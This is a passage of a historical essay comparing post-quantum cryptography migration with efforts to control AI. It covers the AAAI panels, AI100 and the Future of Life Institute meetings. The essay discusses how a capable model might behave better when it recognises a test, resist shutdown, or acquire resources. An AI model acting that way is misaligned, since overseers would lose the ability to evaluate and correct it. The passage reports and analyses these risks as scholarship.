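The biologists of 1974 and 2024 asked their colleagues not to do certain experiments. Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, faced the prospect of a quantum computer that could break much of the encryption on the internet. They set out to replace the encryption rather than ask anyone to stop building the machine. They had the first standard replacements ready in August 2024, when no quantum computer was yet powerful enough to break the existing encryption.

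### Shor's algorithm

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that opens it. In RSA, a widely used version, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key.

Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. For a 2048-bit key, a number of 617 digits, the best known method takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, a written lecture, explains that people assume factoring is hard because the best minds have failed for centuries to make it easy.

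Peter Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* described a much faster way to solve both problems, using a kind of machine that did not yet exist. Shor worked at AT&T's research laboratory, and a preliminary version appeared in the proceedings of a computer science symposium in November 1994.

The method relies on finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat. Halfway through this cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Bigger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and sometimes a second try with a different starting number.

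For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can do the calculation on a huge number of powers at once. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so Shor's method first makes the possibilities interfere like waves. Those that do not fit the cycle mostly cancel out, and the measurement gives a strong clue to the cycle's length. With this method, doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by only a little more than four. A variant breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative to RSA.

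### The competition

Shor's warning was precise, but cryptographers were slow to act on it. In 2006, twelve years after that first version, specialists began a series of workshops on "post-quantum" cryptography, meaning methods that should withstand quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes encryption standards for the US government's computers, asked the public for new algorithms in 2016. Some companies did not wait for the result. *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which says it carries about a quarter of internet traffic, started its own work in 2017.

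Entrants published their designs so that anyone could try to break them. NIST wanted systems that were secure against both ordinary and quantum computers and worked with existing networks. It received 82 entries and eliminated most of them over four rounds, according to Mondaq's *NIST releases three postquantum cryptography standards*. Researchers found many of the faults without a quantum computer. They broke one candidate, SIKE, completely in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, and found several others insecure too. If NIST had standardised SIKE before the flaw was found, the same discovery would have exposed the secrets of people using it.

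NIST (2024) published the first three standards on 13 August 2024 and encouraged administrators to begin switching. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics, but it only makes signatures, so the first standards included no alternative to lattices for agreeing on keys.

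ML-KEM has spread quickly. Most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support it, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

### AI models join the attack

NIST had also asked for additional signature schemes in 2022. One candidate, HAWK, had passed two rounds of expert review when researchers at the AI company Anthropic used their model Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Breaking the smallest version was now expected to take 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers had known about the weakness since June 2026, and they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement in July, according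 to the newsletter qtonicquantum.

Open review also exposes false alarms. On 31 July a researcher posted a quantum attack that, if correct, would have undermined the lattice standards. Three other researchers had refuted it by 15 August, according to the security company Keyfactor.

Anthropic published a more serious result on 30 November. Its models had found a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use. The company had shown the work two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, who responded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The attack has an advantage only when one component of the lattice grows extremely large, and the standards keep that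 component small. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and does not yet know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

The group still advises everyone to keep switching to the new encryption. A quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer operations than the new attack needs, so delay would leave people with weaker protection. The group also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. Collingridge and Croy gave much the same advice for technologies whose faults nobody can yet foresee.

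On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch, and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious any unpublished findings are. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts agreed there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

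### Mosca's inequality

A company can patch a software bug soon after finding it, but cryptography is built into so many systems that replacing it takes years, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains. Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and store them until a quantum computer can open them. Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should switch well before the computer arrives. Mosca's rule for how long before, which Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* sets out, is a simple inequality:

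x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number needed to switch, and z the number until the computer arrives. If x + y is greater than z, a switch started now will come too late for some of the data.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, expects a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 15, and needs 8 years to switch to encryption that resists one. Since 10 + 8 > 15, some of its records will be exposed. A record sent in the eighth year, just before the switch is finished, must stay secret until year 18, but a spy who has kept a copy can read it in year 15. The same is true of everything the hospital sends after the fifth year and before the switch is finished. To protect all its records, the hospital should have started three years earlier. If the computer were 20 years away, the hospital would have two years to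 spare.

Digital signatures mostly need to resist forgery at the time people rely on them, so x is close to zero and the test is roughly whether y exceeds z. This is why Ryan sees more urgency in deploying ML-KEM than the signature standards. But y alone can be long enough to exceed z. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

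### Deadlines and forecasts

Governments and companies have set dates for moving to quantum-resistant encryption without knowing when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, covers the federal government's most valuable and sensitive systems outside national security. It also starts the process of requiring many contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The target for the remaining federal systems is 2035, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026). TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* lists dates set elsewhere.

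| Who is switching | Target |
|---|---|
| Google | 2029 |
| Key US federal systems, for agreeing on keys | End of 2030 |
| Key US federal systems, for digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| G7 countries | 2034 |
| United Kingdom | 2035 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |

Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts milestones in 24 jurisdictions and observes that regulators keep choosing earlier dates for the migration to post-quantum cryptography.

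Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption keep falling. Qubits make frequent errors, so a computer needs many physical qubits to do the work of one reliable qubit. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take about 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Better methods have since brought the estimate below one million qubits, with a running time of days, according to *Brace for impact* (2025).

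A design called Pinnacle would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that it would have to run for nearly a month and depends on much more complicated connections between qubits, so it might be harder to build than a larger, simpler machine. Present machines have only hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Qubit counts are a poor guide to how many years remain, because engineers must also make the qubits work together reliably.

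Forecasts of the date are much vaguer. The US Government Accountability Office's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that some experts expected a code-breaking machine in 10 to 20 years, or roughly between 2034 and 2044. In 2026 Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, predicted that such a machine could arrive by 2030, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. The company has a commercial interest in an early date. In 2015 Mosca put the odds at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031. No such machine has appeared in public so far, but that was the likelier outcome on these odds, so it is little evidence against the 2031 figure.

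How much the American deadline protects depends on when the computer arrives. Counting from the end of 2026, a federal system that switches at the deadline has a y of 4. If the computer arrives in 2034, z is 8, and the only information protected is information that needs to stay secret for no more than four years. If it arrives in 2044, information can stay secret for up to 14 years. If Project Eleven is right about 2030, the deadline is too late to protect almost any information worth stealing.

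### Why this was easier than controlling AI

Cryptographers started work more than 15 years before the danger. Such a long lead time is one of Berger's six discouraging features, but their problem had few of the others. Broken codes were familiar, experts took the threat seriously, and the forecast depended on a single piece of mathematics. From Shor's algorithm, they knew which systems would fail and how the attacker's work would grow with key size. They could design replacements without knowing how engineers would build the computer, so Ord's nearsightedness hardly hindered them.

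AI researchers still have nothing like this. Wiener and Good explained why people might lose control of a machine, but nobody can calculate from their arguments which AI designs would be safe. Even the definition of loss of control is disputed. Mosca's inequality is of limited use for AI because nobody can estimate how long it takes to install a safeguard that does not exist.

Cryptographers could also test their defences immediately, because anyone can check whether an attack recovers the key. For decades, people who worried about AI had no capable system to experiment on. They now have part of this advantage, because researchers can give a current model a task and see whether it stays within its instructions and, if it does not, whether a safeguard stops it.

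These tests are harder to interpret, however. Cryptographers regularly attack shortened versions of a cipher, such as 7 of the 10 rounds of AES, a common standard, to help estimate the strength of the full one. AI researchers have no reliable way to predict from a present model how a much more capable one will behave. A capable model, unlike a lattice, might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Even without that complication, expert reviewers missed HAWK's weakness for two years.

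NIST had the public authority to run the competition, and the government could require its own agencies to adopt the winning algorithms. Government institutes now test AI models, but they have no proven method of controlling AI to turn into a standard, which limits what a standards body could currently do.

Other people could replace the encryption while quantum computing companies went on competing, so the defence did not depend on those companies showing restraint. In AI, the developers of the most capable systems would have to install most of the safeguards themselves, and might fall behind rivals by doing so.

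Even with these advantages, NIST took eight years between its call for algorithms and the first standards, and the first federal deadline comes six years after that. Ord's median date for transformative AI is twelve years away, and Hassabis expects AGI within three years. Installing a safeguard might take far less than six years, because companies can replace an AI model much faster than governments can replace their equipment, but companies would first have to find a safeguard that works.

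## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 AAAI, the main professional society of AI researchers, took up the subject that Michie's group had put off in 1972. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked its members, among other things, to respond to the worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines. They were mostly sceptical that this would happen.

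### Horvitz's commission

Horvitz was responding to public debate rather than to anything in a laboratory. He said the society would eventually have to make some kind of statement, because technologists and worried members of the public were talking more and more about intelligent machines, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Some of these technologists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, looked forward to a "singularity", a point at which machines overtake people and change the world very quickly. Horvitz thought their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief that God will suddenly carry the faithful to heaven.

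AAAI cited Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in its published terms of reference. It asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, whether researchers needed guidelines, and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members, counting the two chairs, included Andrew Ng, who later compared work on evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" and guidelines, Milind Tambe the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law.

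The members held discussions by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them then met in private at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Panellists presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena that July, in a one-hour session listed in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The chairs published an interim report in August.

### The findings

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The control subgroup thought the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. It suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention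 to nearer-term problems that people could act on.

The panel nevertheless supported research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within set limits in every situation, whereas ordinary tests cover only the situations someone tries. For Wiener's bottle factory, it might mean proving in advance that the program must stop when unsold stock reaches a certain level. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, so that researchers could assess how likely and how dangerous each was.

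This advice does not fit well with the plan to reassure the public. A scientist can reasonably want to study something they think is unlikely, but the panel proposed to tell the public that the likelihood was low before anyone had done the work that would help estimate it. The chairs gave no probability or dates, although one subgroup's task was to consider timing.

The panel was more willing to act early against crime. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges described how malicious software might one day learn about people over long periods and then secretly act against them. Its members knew of no such attacks but recommended investing in defences before there was evidence of any. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smoother transfers of control between machines and people. The ethics and law subgroup considered who would be liable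 when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them.

### The comparison with 1975

The chairs picked Asilomar mainly because they thought it a fabulous place for reflection, but also because the biologists had met there in 1975. They hoped to produce a report as clear and readable as the biologists', and shared their sense of social responsibility, but otherwise thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had urgent decisions to make about a fast-moving technique, and had already halted some experiments. Progress in AI had been "relatively graceful", and AI scientists found it somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, encouraged by a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity.

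This was an accurate description of the two fields, and nobody in 2009 knew how to build a machine that could take over AI research. Slow progress gives people more time, but they may still need to start early if protections take long enough to develop, as Mosca's inequality shows for encryption. The chairs did not estimate how long it would take to make AI controllable.

Paul Berg told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opinions harden, as they had over genetically modified food. Horvitz told the newspaper that some AI research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, much as the biologists had required for their riskier experiments, but the interim report does not include this idea.

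### The final report

The chairs wrote in August 2009 that the panel had not yet issued its final report, which The New York Times had said was expected later that year. The report seems never to have appeared. In 2026 the society's page on the panel still had only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, and Horvitz's page, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, listed no final report either. Horvitz (2024) cited the society's web page when he looked back on the panel in *A Moment in Time for AI*.

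The panel held its discussion in private and produced a short summary, so the public never saw the reasoning behind its conclusions. AAAI published no guidelines from the study. This fell short of the thorough public discussion of safeguards that I. J. Good had wanted.

### Whether the reassurance was justified

People who worried about AI soon complained that they could find nothing from the panel to justify its position. The complaint was fair, because the chairs recommended sharing scientists' reasons for being comfortable but did not give those reasons. They came closest with their remark about slow progress, but neither Good's argument nor Wiener's depends on how fast the field is moving.

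One of these critics asked McAllester, who had chaired the control subgroup, about the rationale for the wording. McAllester replied that many people had supported it, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen.

McAllester had already explained his view to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described it in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became useful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. He thought machines could overtake people within a couple of decades and certainly would at some point. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in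 ways computers never can. Language models have since reached McAllester's first milestone, well within a couple of decades.

The interim report did not mention that the chair of the relevant subgroup disagreed with its main message. The chairs wrote of "overall" scepticism, which allows for dissent, but did not say who dissented or why. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University also told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic and convinced that Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and left wanting to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data.

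There is still a good case that the panel's scepticism was reasonable in 2009, because the AI of the time was not impressive. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a program that asked patients about their symptoms and said it was sorry to hear that a child had diarrhoea, and a robot made the news for finding a socket and plugging itself in. Nobody could explain how to get from these systems to one that designed its own successor.

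AI researchers also had a history of embarrassing predictions. The society's later panel on the future of AI research, in AAAI (2025), recalls that over-promising had brought on several "winters", or periods of disillusionment with AI. Many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the community learned not to speculate about the future. Like Fermi in 1939, these researchers thought being careful meant not predicting anything dramatic.

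The evidence therefore supported a low probability of losing control over the following ten years or so, but not general reassurance with no time limit, especially about a danger that could be irreversible. The chairs' report would have been more accurate and useful if they had published McAllester's view beside the majority's and said how far ahead they were looking.

### Etzioni's poll of the fellows

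Oren Etzioni, another member of the panel, later ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. In 2016 he asked AAAI's fellows, whom it honours for their contributions to AI, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. He published the results under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the figures, which are based on 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent.

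| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that Etzioni had criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, then tried to refute him with another one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous. The reply also objected that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's case for preparing well in advance.

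The second objection is more serious, because asking experts when superintelligence will arrive does not establish whether they see it as a threat. A fellow who expected a dangerous superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as one who expected a harmless one in 2300. Three quarters of those who replied thought superintelligence would arrive eventually, which gives little support to Etzioni's headline.

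The poll's forecast has been accurate so far. No respondent expected superintelligence within ten years, and nobody had built it by the end of 2026. The majority's answer cannot be confirmed before 2041, but it would be badly wrong if AGI arrived as soon as Hassabis expects and superintelligence soon followed.

### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's most lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to its website, Horvitz proposed a century-long programme because the panel's questions had proved too large for a single study. Stanford University accepted the proposal in 2014, and the programme has an endowment to continue for as long as Stanford exists. Every five years, a standing committee with rotating members recruits a new panel of experts to assess AI and its effects on society. The committee's present chair, Sheila McIlraith, served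 on the 2008 panel.

The rotating committee and public archive suit the slow pace of science that Wiener noted, because they let later panels compare their predecessors' judgements with what happened.

The founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), listed 18 possible subjects, including loss of control. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help prevent them. These questions were more open than the interim report had suggested. But Horvitz also wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and worried that premature fear might slow or stop valuable research. He expected the harm from delays in using good AI systems, in hospitals for example, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised.

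The study's second report, in 2021, urged people to pay attention to everyday uses and abuses of AI, according to GeekWire. A panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University published the third on 10 November 2026. One conclusion listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* is that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

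A five-year cycle suits AI less well today than it did in 2014. The 2026 panel observed that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The study has partly made up for the slow cycle with the AI Index, an annual survey of AI's capabilities and influence. But the study was set up to assess and advise, so it cannot require an AI company to do anything.

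### The 2025 panel

Sixteen years after the Asilomar meeting, AAAI published another presidential study, this time on the future of AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, worked on it with 24 other researchers from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. Seven of them had been on the earlier panel, including Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni. They covered 17 topics and, unlike the earlier panel, published a full report and surveyed the wider AI community. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked or studied mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

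According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent of the survey's respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77 per cent chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* treated the survey as a judgement on the field's direction. The survey is much weaker evidence about when AGI might arrive, because researchers can change their methods. By November 2026 Wooldridge's panel was already expecting the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

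The questions on ethics and safety concerned the main problems and what to do about them:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the subject relevant to your research? | Relevant or very relevant: 67.5% |
| Which ethical challenges are most pressing? | Misinformation 75%, privacy 59%, responsibility 49% |
| What would help most with safety? | Work across disciplines 86%, education 74%, technical research 72%, regulation 61% |
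| How should people who study present harms and people who study long-term risks relate? | Coordinate more effectively: 56% |

Loss of control is not among the top three challenges. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so these figures probably overstate the wider community's interest in safety.

The chapter on ethics and safety, by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, is a much larger change from 2009. It presents the argument for loss of control, which the earlier panel had neither stated nor answered. Like Wiener, Conitzer and Russell start from the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. They add that almost any goal gives a very capable system reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources, which would make it harder to stop. They call machines taking control "the obvious consequence" of making them more capable than people. The later panel's findings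 are its members' opinions and do not commit the society, but in 2009 the society's experts had proposed to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

Conitzer and Russell also explain that the society had done so little in between because academic AI researchers were averse to speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Bostrom therefore took over that role.

### The judgements of 2009 in hindsight

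The panel best anticipated dangers whose workings its members could already describe. They worried that criminals would use software to imitate human speech, and by 2025 romance scammers were using AI to change their faces during video calls. Wooldridge's panel now lists cybersecurity as a major area of risk. Members of the earlier panel also agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, and Conitzer and Russell wrote in 2025 that autonomous weapons had "arrived in force".

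The panel's judgement about loss of control still literally holds, since nobody has lost control of AI on a large scale. But the slow progress that made its members comfortable has ended. Conitzer and Russell point out that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with instructions in plain English. They add that today's alignment methods tend to be extremely brittle.

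The advice on verification was sound, but the field has only partly followed it. Engineers routinely use formal proofs to check computer chips and some software. For neural networks, researchers have put much of their effort into proving that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph, will not change the answer. Such proofs are useful, but they fall far short of covering everything that a system might do when it writes programs or runs errands on the internet. In 2014 Horvitz wrote that much work remained on proving that autonomous systems would behave safely.

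Researchers use tests in place of proofs to evaluate AI systems, and 75 per cent of the society's members who answered the 2025 survey agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research. Conitzer and Russell asked whether anyone could formally verify that a system was safe, or whether this was "hopeless in the age of neural networks". They also asked what the early signs of AI escaping human control might be, a question the 2008 panel could have started to investigate.

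## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings and the IEEE guidelines, 2015 to 2019

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit from outside the field, brought AI researchers together to discuss the subject that a professional society within the field had studied in its 2008 panel. Many of the researchers came away asking for more research. The institute, based in Boston, began in 2014 and relied on volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and one of its founders was Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The engineers' society IEEE, which has more than 400,000 members, started its own work soon after the meeting and published draft guidelines on the ethics of AI in 2016.

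### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The institute held its first large meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, and AI researchers had a large part in planning it. Five of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked for Google, DeepMind or Microsoft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel.

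In one three-hour session, Selman, Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, discussed whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and what people could do in advance to make a good outcome more likely. Other sessions covered economics, law and the route to human-level AI. The programme included lawyers, economists and philosophers, which made the meeting much closer to what the director of Villa Serbelloni had wanted in 1972.

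No journalists attended, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission. The organisers did not make the meeting public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*. Privacy probably helped, because AI researchers had learned not to speculate about the future in public. It also means that outsiders cannot tell how much anyone's opinion changed.

Most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, Pressenza reports. The article concludes that safety research should start at once because it might take decades. Mosca's inequality rests on the same reasoning, but here the arrival date and the time needed for research are both guesses, and the arrival date comes from an invited audience.

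### The open letter

On 11 January the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It had just over 70 initial signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and all three founders of DeepMind. The total later passed 11,000. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that many AAAI fellows had signed it.

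The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and cites the AAAI panel as a forerunner. It does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, which made it easy to sign. Oren Etzioni, who later used his poll of AAAI's fellows to play down the threat from superintelligence, signed it. The signatures therefore show broad support for safety research, but not how many signatories thought people might lose control of AI.

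### The research agenda

The more controversial material was in a document attached to the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published the document as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It divided the technical work into four areas, each with a near-term and a long-term part.

| Area | Near-term work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: proving that a system meets its specification | Proofs about software components and learning systems | Proofs about systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
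| Validity: making sure the specification is the right one | Rules for good behaviour in particular uses, such as driving | Systems that learn human values by observing people |
| Security: preventing manipulation by outsiders | Detecting intrusions and malicious software | "Containers" for AI systems that might behave badly |
| Control: correcting a system once it is running | Handing control between machines and people | Systems that do not resist shutdown or changes to their goals |

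The distinction between the first two areas shows a limit of the AAAI panel's advice to verify AI systems. A proof shows only that a system will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. Russell and his colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its specification, but not that the specification is right, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

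Self-improving systems raise a further problem, because a machine that designs a successor may be unable to verify the successor's reasoning in the obvious way. A result of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system like it is reliable. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this. On control, they thought research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to avoid being switched off or altered, looked feasible and useful. A system has an incentive to keep running because it usually cannot finish its task once it is off. Russell and Conitzer described this incentive again in 2025.

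Russell and his colleagues justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. The comparison supports a modest budget, but an insurer reliably pays out after a fire, whereas research may produce nothing useful. Their list of specific problems is a better argument. Andrew Ng had said that he did not know how to work productively on evil AI, and the list gave computer scientists several projects they could begin. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a label they rejected.

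### Musk's grants

Musk gave the institute $10 million four days after the letter appeared. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who considered safety important, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Of this, $6 million came from Musk's donation and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grants lasted up to three years and averaged less than $200,000, although the largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation for whichever areas proved most promising.

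Three projects studied how AI systems could learn people's preferences by observing them. Dietterich studied how a learning system could recognize situations its designers had not anticipated, and Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, worked on systems that explain their decisions. MIRI received a grant for research on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Other grants paid for a policy centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge and for work on the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. Cotton-Barratt's research on when to do safety work received $119,670, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*.

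Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the institute's grants as the first explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety. Tegmark made a broader claim to Bloomberg, that all earlier investments had gone into making AI more intelligent and this was the first in managing it wisely (Carrier Management, 2015). His claim is less credible because MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute already had donors.

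Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but described several faults. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading universities dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to keep budgets small might be one reason, and might also explain why deep learning, then at the forefront of AI research, was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning became the basis of today's most capable models, so the programme had too little work in the area that turned out to matter most. Ord's point that it is hard to foresee which early work will be useful only partly excuses this, since the funders could already see the field moving towards deep learning.

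### Drafting the 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute held its second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers agreed on how to manage the technology. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they did this.

The Asilomar organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles. They sent the list to participants before the meeting and revised it heavily in response to their feedback. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added others, and wrote competing versions of several. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

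The Asilomar organisers required 90 per cent support for each principle separately, so the result does not show how many participants supported all 23. A threshold that high prevents a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also favours vague wording, because each specific demand gives someone a reason to vote no.

### Human control, capability and self-improvement

Three of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear directly on the control problem. Under principle 16, on human control, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, to achieve goals that people have chosen. This covers the choice to delegate but not what happens afterward. Wiener's factory owner had chosen both the goal and the machine, and still found out too late that the line should have stopped. The principle would have been stronger if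 it had also required that people be able to take back the decisions they delegate.

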